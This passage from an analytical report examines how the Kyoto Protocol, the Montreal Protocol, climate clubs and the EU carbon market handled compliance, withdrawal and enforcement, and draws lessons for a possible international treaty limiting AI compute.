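Governments agreed on Kyoto's second round of targets in December 2012, the last month of the first period, when they all knew roughly how their emissions compared with their first targets. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no new targets, so the deduction could not have affected them. The delay would matter even more in a compute treaty, because a country that exceeded its limit might already have a more capable AI system by the time the penalty applied.

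### Article 18

The treaty left its penalties to later talks. Under Article 18, any procedures with "binding consequences" would need an amendment. An amendment requires acceptance by three-quarters of the members and binds only those that accept it, so a country that expected to miss its target could have refused the amendment and escaped the penalties.

Saudi Arabia proposed an amendment at the 2005 meeting in Montreal, where governments also considered a draft decision, UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005). They adopted the rules as an ordinary decision, and no amendment followed.

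This made little difference to suspensions. Governments had created the trading rules by decision, so they could make good reporting a condition of trading by decision too. The deduction had a weaker legal basis because it would have reduced an amount that the treaty itself assigned. A country could have argued that it had never agreed to such a cut. No country tested this argument, because the committee never had to impose a deduction.

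### The cases

The enforcement branch's cases were mostly about inventories and registries. In six of the early ones it suspended a country from trading.

| | Suspended | Reinstated | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 7 months |
| Croatia | 26 November 2009 | 8 February 2012 | 26 months |
| Bulgaria | 28 June 2010 | 4 February 2011 | 7 months |
| Romania | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 10½ months |
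| Ukraine | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 | 10 months |

In 2007, Greece's environment ministry took over the emissions inventory from a contractor, then gave part of the work to another contractor. Reviewers could not meet the new staff or find out how the old team had passed on its knowledge, and an inventory due in April arrived in November. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) records that Greece submitted its next inventory on time, but the committee's enforcement branch still suspended the country from trading because it wanted proof that the system would survive another change of staff. In October 2008, the branch sent back Greece's first plan for fixing the problem because it lacked detail. It restored Greece's trading rights the following month, after the country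 submitted more information.

Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine also had inventory systems that fell short of the guidelines. Bulgaria submitted an incomplete plan and then a full one, and the branch waited for the next expert review before lifting the suspension. Romania had to send three progress reports. Ukraine asked for its rights back after about three months, but the branch made it wait because Ukraine had not yet carried out its full plan.

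Lithuania's main problem was its data on forests and land use. The branch turned down Lithuania's first request for reinstatement in July 2012 and agreed to the second after reviewers visited the country in September.

Croatia added 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions, relying on a decision that governments had made under the 1992 climate convention (Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*). With a target of 95% of base-year emissions over a five-year period, this would have given it 3.5 × 0.95 × 5 = 16.6 million extra tradable units. The enforcement branch ruled that the decision did not apply to Kyoto. Croatia appealed to the full meeting of governments, claiming it had been denied a fair hearing, and refused to submit a plan in the meantime. The governments began considering the appeal in 2010 but had not finished when Croatia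 withdrew it in August 2011. Croatia accepted the reviewers' figures that December.

Two countries avoided suspension. Canada had not set up its registry when reviewers visited, but had one by its hearing in June 2008, and the branch dropped the case. Canada then asked the branch to delete a sentence saying it had broken the rules earlier that year. In 2012 the branch found that Slovakia's inventory system was partly failing, but let the country keep trading while it fixed the system.

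The enforcement branch took up another case against Ukraine in 2016, over the report meant to show that the country had met its target, and closed it a year later. The UNFCCC also lists cases against Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein.

A country with a sound inventory could still sell poor credits. Ukraine regained its trading rights in 2012, while it was rushing to register weak Joint Implementation projects. The committee had no role in judging those projects. The body that supervised Joint Implementation proposed giving the committee that role the same year, when the first period was nearly over.

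### How far politics stayed out

Committee members served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and could not discuss a pending case with the country concerned. The committee broadcast the public parts of its meetings online. Its enforcement branch had little room to bargain because the rules tied each kind of breach to particular sanctions. The branch confirmed the finding against Greece by eight votes to one.

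But governments nominated the members, and some members also depended on them for travel money, which the committee described as a threat to its independence. The branch often had trouble getting enough members to attend its meetings. It delayed its preliminary finding against Ukraine for this reason, and UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012) shows that it had to collect missing votes electronically for four of six meetings.

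The facilitative branch had more discretion and found it harder to act. In 2006 South Africa, on behalf of developing countries, asked it to look into late reports from 15 industrialised countries. Its members could not agree whether to proceed or drop the matter for most of those countries.

### Canada's withdrawal

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but official projections put them at 21% above it. Its base-year emissions were about 594 million tonnes, so the gap of 27 percentage points comes to 160 million tonnes a year, or roughly 800 million units over the five-year period. The government that took office in 2006 had not negotiated or ratified the treaty, and it told reviewers that it did not plan to make much use of the trading mechanisms.

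Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, said in December 2011 that staying in the protocol would mean sending C$14 billion abroad without helping the environment. For 800 million units, that works out at about C$17.50 each, which looks too high. Estonia had sold its spare allowances for about €5.30 each, and at that price the units would have cost €4.2 billion, less than half of Kent's figure. Buying so many might have raised the price, but Ukraine alone had some 2 billion units that it could not sell.

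Kent's environmental argument was stronger. If Canada had bought surplus allowances from Ukraine, it would have complied in full without anyone emitting less. Canada's withdrawal probably did more harm by setting a precedent than by avoiding payments for allowances.

The treaty allowed any member to leave with a year's notice. Canada left on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the first period. The final accounting took place in 2015, when Canada no longer had a target, so it faced no penalty under the treaty. If it had stayed and bought no units, it would have lost about 1.04 billion units under the 1.3 rule, nearly two years' worth of its permitted emissions.

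The committee had anticipated the problem but acted late. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2011) notes that the facilitative branch discussed reports of possible trouble in Canada and Italy in October 2011 and put off a decision. The branch opened its first early warning case by writing to Canada in February 2012, after the notice of withdrawal. Canada replied that it saw "little value in further engagement", and the branch closed the matter in October 2012.

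In the same letter, Canada reaffirmed a new, non-binding pledge to cut its emissions to 607 million tonnes a year by 2020, about 2% above its 1990 level. Its Kyoto target had been 558 million tonnes.

### The United States stays out

The United States signed the treaty in 1998 but never ratified it, which would have required the support of two-thirds of the Senate. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set limits for industrialised countries without new commitments from developing ones in the same period. American negotiators accepted a 7% emissions cut anyway. President Clinton did not submit the treaty to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in March 2001, citing its cost and the lack of targets for China and India.

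The committee could do nothing about this, because a state that has not ratified a treaty is not bound by it. The refusal also gave more bargaining power to countries such as Japan and Russia, whose ratification the treaty now needed to take effect. They used it at Marrakesh to get more generous rules on forests. Australia also refused to ratify at first, but did so after an election in 2007.

### Who pays when a seller runs short?

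Canada could have done worse by selling units before it left and keeping the money. The reserve rule let most countries sell a tenth of their units. For Canada that was about 279 million, worth almost €1.5 billion at Estonia's price. Canada did not sell them, but if it had, nothing in the treaty would have recovered the units.

This gap existed because Kyoto used seller liability. A unit stayed valid whatever happened to the country that sold it, and the seller was responsible for any shortage. Under the alternative, buyer liability, if a seller ended up short, some or all of the units it had sold would become void, and the buyers would have to replace them.

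Suppose a country has 100 units, emits 100 tonnes and sells 10 units at €10 each.

| | Seller liability | Buyer liability |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 units sold | Remain valid | Become void |
| Who must make up the shortage | The seller, who loses 13 units in the next period | The buyer, who must find 10 more units |
| If the seller leaves the treaty | Nobody makes it up | The buyer still makes it up |

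Buyer liability gives buyers a reason to check the seller. If a safe unit costs €10, a buyer who thinks a unit has a 20% chance of becoming void should pay no more than €8 for it. Countries with good records would then earn more from their sales, without any action by a committee.

The drawback is that units would no longer be interchangeable. A company that bought allowances from a foreign factory could lose them, perhaps years later, because the factory's government had missed its national target. Many companies would stay away or buy only from the safest countries, and this would reduce the savings from trade. The treaty would also need a rule on which units to cancel, such as the last ones sold or an equal share of every sale.

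Seller liability makes sense if the treaty can punish sellers, which Kyoto mostly couldn't. Its rules still worked in the first period because the big sellers, such as Ukraine, had far more units than they needed. The same rules would be more likely to fail in a treaty with tight limits and no surplus. Buyer liability looks safer in such a treaty, at least for trade between governments, which can judge one another's plans better than a company can.

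### Help or penalties?

The inventory cases largely fit Chayes and Chayes's view that states break treaties because they lack the means to comply or because the rules are unclear. Greece had a staffing problem, and Croatia relied on a decision whose scope was open to dispute. Publicity must have mattered too, because Canada argued over one sentence about a case it had already won.

It is less clear whether suspension sped up the repairs. Slovakia kept its trading rights and took from August 2012 to July 2013 to settle its case, about as long as Romania and Lithuania took while suspended. But Slovakia is only one country, and its faults were less serious. Ukraine, which had the most units to sell, regained its trading rights after five months, so losing them may have made it act faster.

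But better record-keeping is cheap, and governments had little reason to resist it. As Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect, the main difficulty came with a target that was expensive to meet. Canada turned down the facilitative branch's offer of advice. Stiffer penalties inside the treaty would not have worked any better, because they would only have given Canada another reason to leave.

Japan met its target despite the weak penalties, but its bill was smaller than Canada's would have been. Canada was short about twice as many units as Japan acquired, and its economy was less than a third the size of Japan's. A country's concern for its reputation may be enough to make it comply when compliance is fairly cheap, but when compliance is expensive, a treaty probably needs penalties that still apply after a country leaves, such as trade restrictions.

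## What makes states join such a treaty, accept a tight limit and stay?

Canada left Kyoto once staying looked expensive, and the treaty had no penalty for leaving. Economists have asked since the early 1990s whether a treaty can do better when no outside authority can enforce it. Most of their models predict that a treaty can have many members or tight limits, but rarely both, unless countries lose something else by staying out. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had both many members and tight limits.

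### A treaty that only three countries would keep

A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) modelled how much such a treaty can achieve.

The simplest version has N identical countries. Each unit of pollution that anyone cuts is worth b to every country. A country that cuts q units pays cq²/2, so its last unit costs cq. The largest stable treaty follows in five steps:

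1. An outsider cuts until its last unit costs as much as that unit is worth to itself. This gives cq = b, so it cuts b/c.
2. A treaty with k members counts the benefit to all of them. Each member cuts until cq = kb, so it cuts kb/c.
3. A member that leaves reduces its own cut from kb/c to b/c. Its costs fall from k²b²/2c to b²/2c, which saves it (k² − 1)b²/2c.
4. The other k − 1 members no longer count the benefit to the country that left, so each of them cuts b/c less. That makes (k − 1)b/c in total, and the leaver's own cut has shrunk by the same amount. The leaver therefore loses 2(k − 1)b/c units of abatement, worth 2(k − 1)b²/c to it.
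5. Staying pays if this loss is at least as large as the saving, or 2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2. Dividing both sides by k − 1 gives 2 ≥ (k + 1)/2, so k can be at most 3.

A member's loss from leaving rises linearly with the number of members, k, but its saving rises with k². Because b, c and N cancel out, the treaty can hold at most three members, however serious the problem is.

In a later report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture organisation, Barrett worked through an example with ten countries, b = 10 and c = 0.25. With no treaty, each country gets a payoff of 3,800 and the total cut is 400.

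| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to one that leaves | Total cut before it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 480 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 640 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 6,200 | 880 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 32,600 | 4,000 |

A country is indifferent between becoming the third member and staying out, and Barrett assumes that it joins. Full cooperation would make all ten countries five times better off than no treaty, but each could do better still by leaving. The stable treaty of three captures about 12% of the possible gain. With 190 countries, a treaty of three would capture about 0.03%.

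### What the limit of three depends on

Kyoto kept 36 full members through its first period, while the model allows only three. The most likely reason for the difference is that members in the model always choose the limit that is best for the group, however much it costs each of them. Kyoto's negotiators did not set limits that way, and a country with an easy target has little to gain by leaving. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) shows that a treaty can be large if its members cooperate only partly.

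In FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, Barrett similarly argues that a treaty among a great many countries lasts only if they gain little from it, while a treaty among a few can achieve a lot. His example of success is the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had four members. A compute treaty may be more like the seal treaty than Kyoto in this respect, because few countries can build the largest AI clusters, and the United States and China matter most.

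The number of countries that will join also depends on how the cost of cutting emissions rises. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, still assume that every unit cut is worth the same. They prove that no more than three countries will join if the cost of cutting one more unit rises at a steady or increasing rate. But in practice that cost can level off, for example when a country starts using a new technology that it can expand at a constant cost, and then a treaty of any size can be stable.

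In one of their simpler cases, each country can cut only one unit, which costs it 19.5 and is worth 1 to every country. Nineteen members would not cut, because each unit would cost 19.5 and bring them only 19 in total. Twenty members would, because they would gain 20. If one of the twenty left, the rest would stop cutting, so the leaver would lose 20 to save 19.5. It therefore stays, but its net gain is only 0.5. The treaty is this large because losing any member would end the cuts, and that happens only when cutting is barely worth the cost.

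Negotiators can also make members indispensable by setting a minimum level of participation for the treaty to take effect, as Kyoto's did with the 55% condition for ratification. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* tested this idea in an experiment where players voted on how many members a treaty would need. The rule worked very well when the best outcome required everyone to join. When the best outcome required only some players to join, they often blocked profitable treaties, possibly because they disliked letting others free-ride.

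The model also has only one round, while real governments meet repeatedly and can punish one another. In Barrett's example, any number of countries can sustain full cooperation if they all threaten to stop cutting emissions for good once anyone cheats, provided they value next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. But the threat isn't credible, as the FAO report explains, because governments that carried it out would hurt themselves and would soon agree to start cutting again. Barrett therefore also worked out what countries can achieve with threats they would carry out. In one set of examples, the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation rises from 67 to 102, but only as the gains from cooperating fall by more than half.

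Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* also finds a limit of three members with many rounds and very patient governments, if the treaty fixes both emissions and investment in clean technology. If it fixes only emissions, and the members choose how long it lasts, many more countries may join. When one country stays out, the others sign a short treaty while they wait for it to return. They invest little under a short treaty, because a country with plenty of clean technology can expect a tougher target in the next round. The absent country then suffers from the extra pollution. This may explain why some large treaties survive, but only if the members expect the absent country to return, and they may not.

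### Countries that set their own allowances

Helm (2003), in *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices*, found that when each government chooses its own number of allowances, the cheaper cuts that trade allows don't necessarily lead to tighter limits. Governments that care more about pollution usually issue fewer allowances once these are tradable. But governments that care less may issue more because they can sell them, so the total can rise.

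Suppose that cutting emissions by q units costs country A q² and country B 3q². Without a limit, each would emit 100 units. Each unit cut is worth 30 to A and 6 to B. If they cannot trade, each country cuts until its last unit costs as much as that unit is worth to it, so A cuts 15 units and B cuts one.

If A and B can trade, B has a reason to issue extra allowances and sell them to A. B stops when the falling price and the harm from extra pollution outweigh the income from one more sale. If each government issues the number of allowances that is best for it given the other's choice, the price settles at 18, the average of 30 and 6. A then cuts 9 units and B cuts 3.

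| | Allowances without trade | Allowances with trade | Emissions with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 83 | 91 |
| B | 99 | 105 | 97 |
| Total | 184 | 188 | 188 |

B issues more allowances than it would have used with no limit, so it has created its own hot air. A issues two fewer to offset some of this, but total emissions still rise by four units. A is also worse off than it would be without trade, and would veto the market if it could.

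The result reverses if A is the country that cares less. Total emissions then fall from 192 to 188, and both countries gain. In this example, trade reduces pollution when cuts are expensive in the country that wants cleaner air. *International emissions trading with endogenous taxes* (2010) concludes instead that such a market would mainly redistribute income and leave emissions about where they would be without cooperation.

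Kyoto came fairly close to the situation Helm describes, because most governments supplied their own figures when they knew that trading was likely. The Paris Agreement comes closer still, because countries choose their own targets and may also sell credits.

### One price instead of many quotas

Some economists think governments should stop negotiating quotas. In *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (2014), Martin Weitzman of Harvard University argued that governments should agree on a minimum carbon price instead. Each government would charge at least that much for emissions at home and keep the money.

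A government that bargains over its own quota wants a loose one, because its quota restricts nobody else. If it bargains over a common price, it still has a reason to want a low price, which limits its own costs, but it also has a reason to want a high one, which makes every other country cut emissions more. Weitzman called this second reason a "countervailing force" against free-riding.

Barrett's example of ten identical countries shows how strong this effect can be. A common price p leads each country to cut p/c, so each gets Nbp/c in benefits at a cost of p²/2c. Each country's payoff is highest when p = Nb, which is 100 in the example. At that price each country cuts 400 units, which is best for all ten together, whereas a country choosing its own quota would cut only 40.

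Real countries differ, so they would disagree about the price. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimated the carbon price each region would prefer if a tonne of carbon dioxide did $25 of damage worldwide. South Africa would prefer $9, China $14, the United States $28 and the European Union $38. The GDP-weighted median was $28, so a vote on the price might come close to the efficient level of $25.

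A single price is also simpler to negotiate. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations* contrasts it with bargaining over a separate cap for each country, where every government wants a large cap for itself. Nordhaus adds that deals over quotas are unstable. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally, and any two can approve a new split. Two of them can take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third can then tempt one of them away with a better offer. *Global Carbon Pricing*, a 2017 book edited by Peter Cramton, David MacKay, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft, also bases its treaty on a shared commitment, which each country accepts on condition that the others do.

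A government could undermine the proposal by introducing a carbon tax and quietly cutting its other fuel taxes, or by subsidising the companies that pay. Inspectors would have to judge a country's whole tax system, which may be harder than checking its fuel use. The same price is also a heavier burden for a poor country that relies on coal. A quota system can compensate such a country with extra allowances, but a price agreement needs open payments, which voters in rich countries may dislike more.

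A common price may help countries agree on a tight limit, but it doesn't solve the main problem, which is that countries can stay out. The countervailing force works only on a government that will have to charge whatever price the others agree on.

### Climate clubs

To get countries to join, Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members would charge at least an agreed carbon price at home and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The European Union's carbon border charge is narrower, because it covers only the emissions from making certain imported goods. Nordhaus found that such carbon border charges do little to attract members, since most emissions come from things that countries don't export. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1% of its electricity.

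He tested the club in a model of the 2011 world economy with 15 regions. A region joins if membership increases its income after subtracting climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and the effects of tariffs. The computer starts with some set of members, picks groups of regions at random, and changes the membership of the regions in a group if all of them would gain. It repeats this until it finds no group that would gain from a change, or the same sets of members start to recur.

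Nordhaus ran the model with four carbon prices and with tariffs from 0 to 10% in steps of one percentage point, 44 combinations in all. He reports these results among others:

| Carbon price | Tariff | Regions in the club |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 of 15 |
| $12.50 or $25 | 3% or more | All |
| $50 | 2% | Unstable, about 3 on average |
| $50 | 6% | 13 of 15 |
| $100 | 9% | Unstable, about 4 on average |
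| $100 | 10% | More, but not all |

At a carbon price of $50 a tonne, a 5% tariff was enough to achieve over 90% of the possible gain. At $100 the club mostly failed, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the cost of facing the tariff stays the same. Many regions would then rather pay the tariff than join, and a smaller club puts less pressure on those outside.

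Most of the United States' incentive to join comes from the tariffs it could charge outsiders. Suppose the price is $25 and the other rich countries have joined. With no tariff, joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining. Of the $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding other countries' tariffs and $36.7 billion from charging tariffs on outsiders, because a large economy can push down the prices it pays for imports. Without the gain from charging tariffs, the United States would still benefit from joining, but by only $7.4 billion a year.

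Retaliation could reduce or erase that gain. Nordhaus assumed that governments would amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid outsiders to respond, but Russia has already challenged the much milder border charge at the World Trade Organization. If outsiders imposed their own tariffs, members would lose exports, and a small club facing most of the world would probably suffer more harm than it could cause. Achim Hagen and Jan Schneider give this warning in their 2022 paper, *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*. A club may therefore need several large economies from the start, and the model does not explain how to bring them together. Nordhaus also warned that a club could damage the open trading system and should go ahead only if the climate benefits clearly justify the risk.

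His original model also covered only a single period, while carbon prices would have to rise over time. *Dynamic climate clubs* (Nordhaus, 2021) extended it to many periods and found that tariffs and rapid progress in clean technology could together produce deep cuts, but that neither would be enough alone.

Nordhaus also ran the 2015 model without a tariff, starting with the countries that had Kyoto targets as members. The club collapsed in every run, and he concluded that the treaty "was doomed from the start". That conclusion is too harsh, because most of the real members stayed and complied. The model required members to charge a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from their emissions, while many of Kyoto's members had less demanding obligations, so his result is better evidence that a strict version of Kyoto would have collapsed.

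### The Montreal Protocol

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and its members have phased out almost all the chemicals on its original list, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Osmani and Tol point out that the basic model of treaties cannot explain such high membership. The model leaves out three features of the protocol: a ban on trade with non-members, payments to poorer members, and cuts that were very cheap for rich countries.

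The trade ban came into force in stages. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They later stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid the ban by showing that it kept to the same limits.

In Barrett's model, staying out becomes more attractive as a treaty grows, because outsiders benefit from more cuts. The trade ban instead made staying out more expensive as others joined, because each new member was one less country that an outsider could sell CFCs to or buy them from. The ban also prevented most leakage, since a factory that moved to a non-member could not sell to the main markets. To ensure the treaty started with enough members, negotiators required ratification by at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the world's controlled chemicals.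 The ban worked largely as a threat, so members rarely bore the cost of enforcing it.

Trade bans alone might not have brought large developing countries into the Montreal Protocol. China and India, which had big home markets and wanted cheap refrigerators for their growing populations, refused to join on the original terms. In 1990 rich members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing members the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got about ten more years to complete the phase-out. The fund has since spent billions of dollars on specific projects, such as converting factories. A country can't collect money from it simply for holding surplus allowances, as it could under Kyoto.

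The protocol also let members trade part of their production limits, if the two members' total production stayed within their combined limit and they told the treaty's secretariat. A chemical company could then close a small plant in one country and supply its customers from a larger one elsewhere. This made the phase-out cheaper, but it was probably not a major reason to join, because the limits were falling towards zero and the rights soon lost their value.

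### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 members should have stopped nearly all production of CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the air was falling only half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but these leaks could not easily explain the rise, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

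Differences in CFC-11 levels between the hemispheres pointed to a source in the north, and air samples suggested eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and several admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of new emissions to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. There were too few stations in other regions to locate the rest.

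China inspected factories and closed illegal plants. Two studies in *Nature* in 2021 found that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. No member imposed trade sanctions. Exposure and pressure seem to have been enough to make China act, perhaps because its government had already banned the chemical and gained nothing from protecting small foam producers. It might have resisted more if the secret production had mattered to the state.

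The episode also shows how much the protocol relied on the chemistry of the gases it covers. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, so scientists could measure the world's total without entering a factory. Even so, they took about five years to notice the problem and another year to locate much of it. AI chips release no gas that would reveal what they are computing, so their use could not be monitored this way.

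### How much did cheap substitutes matter?

Signing was an easy decision for the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country acted, the same cuts would have been worth about $1.4 trillion. In Barrett's terms, the United States had no reason to free-ride because its own benefit far exceeded its costs.

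The chemical industry was also easier to change than the energy system. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Companies that expected to sell the replacements could profit from a ban. Limits on carbon dioxide, by contrast, threaten the main product of coal and oil companies and affect almost everything a country does.

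Many substitutes for CFCs were not ready when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The first limits required only a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s. Once companies knew that the market for CFCs would shrink, they invested in alternatives, and some users saved money by switching to water-based cleaning. Governments then tightened the limits several times. The treaty therefore helped bring about the low costs that made it successful.

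Cheap substitutes probably explain most of what the rich countries did. They explain less about India or China, where new factories would have been expensive and people had less to gain because they had darker skin or were less exposed to the costs of skin cancer treatment. The fund and the trade ban must have mattered more there. Neither would have been credible if substitutes had been very expensive, because rich countries would have had to pay far more into the fund and would have been less willing to give up CFCs themselves.

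## Which later trading regimes worked, and what did they change?

Trading played only a small part in the Montreal Protocol's success. Four later regimes depend much more on trading, and they differ mainly in whom they bind. The European Union's carbon market limits companies' emissions under laws that courts enforce. Article 6.2 of the Paris Agreement lets governments trade emission cuts, but each government chooses its own target. A planned framework for international shipping would set a standard for every large ship, though governments have twice put off adopting it. In the Pacific, a group of island states sells a fixed number of tuna fishing days.

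| | EU carbon market | Article 6.2 | Shipping framework, as approved in 2025 | Vessel Day Scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies | Countries, by targets they choose | Ships over 5,000 gross tonnage | Pacific island states and the boats they license |
| What is counted | Tonnes emitted | Tonnes moved between national accounts | Emissions per unit of energy | Days spent fishing |
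| Who checks | Independent auditors and national regulators | Experts who review governments' reports | The ship's flag state and the ports it visits | Satellite trackers and observers on board |
| What a breach costs | €100 a tonne, plus the missing allowance | No fine | Whatever flag and port states impose | Fewer days later for the state, loss of access for the boat |
| Result | Measurable cuts | Few transfers | Not adopted | Much higher revenue, but also a larger catch per day |

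### The EU puts the cap on companies

The EU's market covers more than 12,000 power stations and factories. Each year, operators report their emissions, pay an independent auditor to check the figures, and hand over one allowance for every tonne. The fine for each missing allowance was €40 until 2007 and €100 after that (Bayer and Aklin, 2020, *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*). It has risen with inflation in recent years.

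A company that pays the fine must still buy the allowances it was missing. Allowances averaged about €82 in the third quarter of 2026, so a company that was 1,000 short would pay at least €100,000 in fines and about €82,000 for the allowances. Kyoto's penalty was a deduction from a future target that the offending country could help to negotiate, but a European company cannot negotiate its fine or withdraw from EU law.

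A member state that wanted to escape the EU's cap would have to leave the EU, giving up far more than a carbon market. Canada, by contrast, left Kyoto with a year's notice and lost nothing else. The United Kingdom left the EU for other reasons and set up its own carbon market in 2021.

The first trading phase, from 2005 to 2007, went badly despite strong enforcement. Each government decided how many allowances its own companies would get. Nobody had reliable figures for individual factories' past emissions, so companies had an incentive to exaggerate them. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) report in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* that the price of an allowance climbed above €30, then halved in April 2006 when evidence emerged that companies had more allowances than they needed. By the end of 2007, an allowance was worth almost nothing.

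The price fell to zero because there were more allowances than tonnes of emissions, and companies could not carry the spare ones over into 2008. Kyoto's negotiators had created hot air for whole countries, and EU governments did much the same for factories, but the EU could correct its mistake within a few years. It let companies save allowances from 2008 onwards, and in 2013 it replaced the national plans with a single cap and made most power stations buy their allowances at auction.

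Saving allowances stopped the price from falling to zero but let a surplus build up. After the recession, and after companies had used large numbers of cheap Kyoto credits, the market had about 2 billion spare allowances, more than a year's worth of emissions. In 2019 the EU started a reserve that adjusts the supply by formula. Under rules revised in 2023:

- If the surplus is above 1,096 million allowances, the reserve takes in 24% of it over the following year, by holding back allowances that governments would have auctioned.
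- If it is between 833 million and 1,096 million, the reserve takes only the part above 833 million.
- If it falls below 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million.

With a surplus of 1,200 million allowances, for example, the reserve would take 288 million. The rules also cancel any allowances the reserve holds above 400 million, which permanently removes part of the old surplus. Traders reacted before the reserve opened. Bayer and Aklin note that the price rose from around €5 to about €20 by late 2018, which they attribute to the reforms.

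This idea would be fairly easy to write into a treaty. Kyoto's negotiators could have written a formula for shrinking the former communist countries' surplus, but Russia and Ukraine might not have signed.

### Fraud and theft

Allowances attract criminals because they are valuable, easy to move and exist only as entries in a database. The costliest fraud was the theft of value-added tax. Traders bought allowances from another EU country free of the tax, sold them at home with the tax added, and vanished without passing it on to the government. With a 20% tax, a trader could steal €2 on each sale of a €10 allowance, and the same allowance could be used again within minutes. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2009 that governments had lost about €5 billion in 18 months, and that in some countries fraudsters accounted for up to 90% of trading. Governments stopped the fraud by making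 the buyer, not the seller, responsible for the tax.

Thieves also broke into company accounts. The cement maker Holcim lost 1.6 million allowances from its Romanian account in November 2010. After more thefts in January 2011, the European Commission suspended transfers across the whole system, and some countries' registries stayed shut for weeks. Every allowance had a serial number, so investigators could often trace the stolen ones, but it was still unclear who owned them because honest companies had bought some. The EU later moved all the accounts into a single registry with stricter security and gave good-faith buyers a clear right to keep their allowances.

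Neither crime loosened the cap, since a stolen allowance still covers only one tonne. But the registries that failed were the same national ones that governments used for Kyoto units, and the checks on each transfer were not designed to detect orders given by thieves.

### How much did the EU's market cut?

Power stations and factories in the market emitted about half as much in 2024 as in 2005. Wind and solar subsidies, the recession and the decline of some heavy industry all contributed to the fall, so the market's own effect has to be estimated.

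Bayer and Aklin used sectors the market does not cover to estimate what would have happened without the market in the sectors it does cover. They used generalized synthetic control, the same method Maamoun applied to Kyoto.

| Start of the policy | Effect on covered emissions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, the pilot phase | 8.1% lower | 1.7% to 13.2% lower |
| 2008, the second phase | 11.5% lower | 5.4% to 16.9% lower |

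From 2008 to 2016 this saving comes to about 1.2 billion tonnes, which is 3.8% of the EU's total emissions, or about 7.5% of covered emissions. The 7.5% is lower than the 11.5%, presumably because the 11.5% is an average across countries and some of the biggest emitters cut by a smaller percentage.

The researchers ran the same test on transport, which the market did not cover, and found no fall. They also moved the supposed start date a few years either way, and the result did not appear. The comparison between sectors is the weak point, because cars and home heating are not much like power stations, and a government that subsidised wind farms would have cut emissions only in the covered sector. Controlling for renewable electricity made little difference, which eases the concern about subsidies, but a country-level study can't fully separate the effects of policies introduced at the same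 time.

Colmer and colleagues could make a closer comparison because they had data on individual French manufacturers. The market covers a combustion plant only if it has a capacity of at least 20 megawatts. A company with a 25-megawatt plant and a 5-megawatt plant is therefore in the market, while a company with two 15-megawatt plants is not, although both have the same total capacity. The study paired 149 regulated companies with similar unregulated ones in the same industry and followed both groups from 1996 to 2012.

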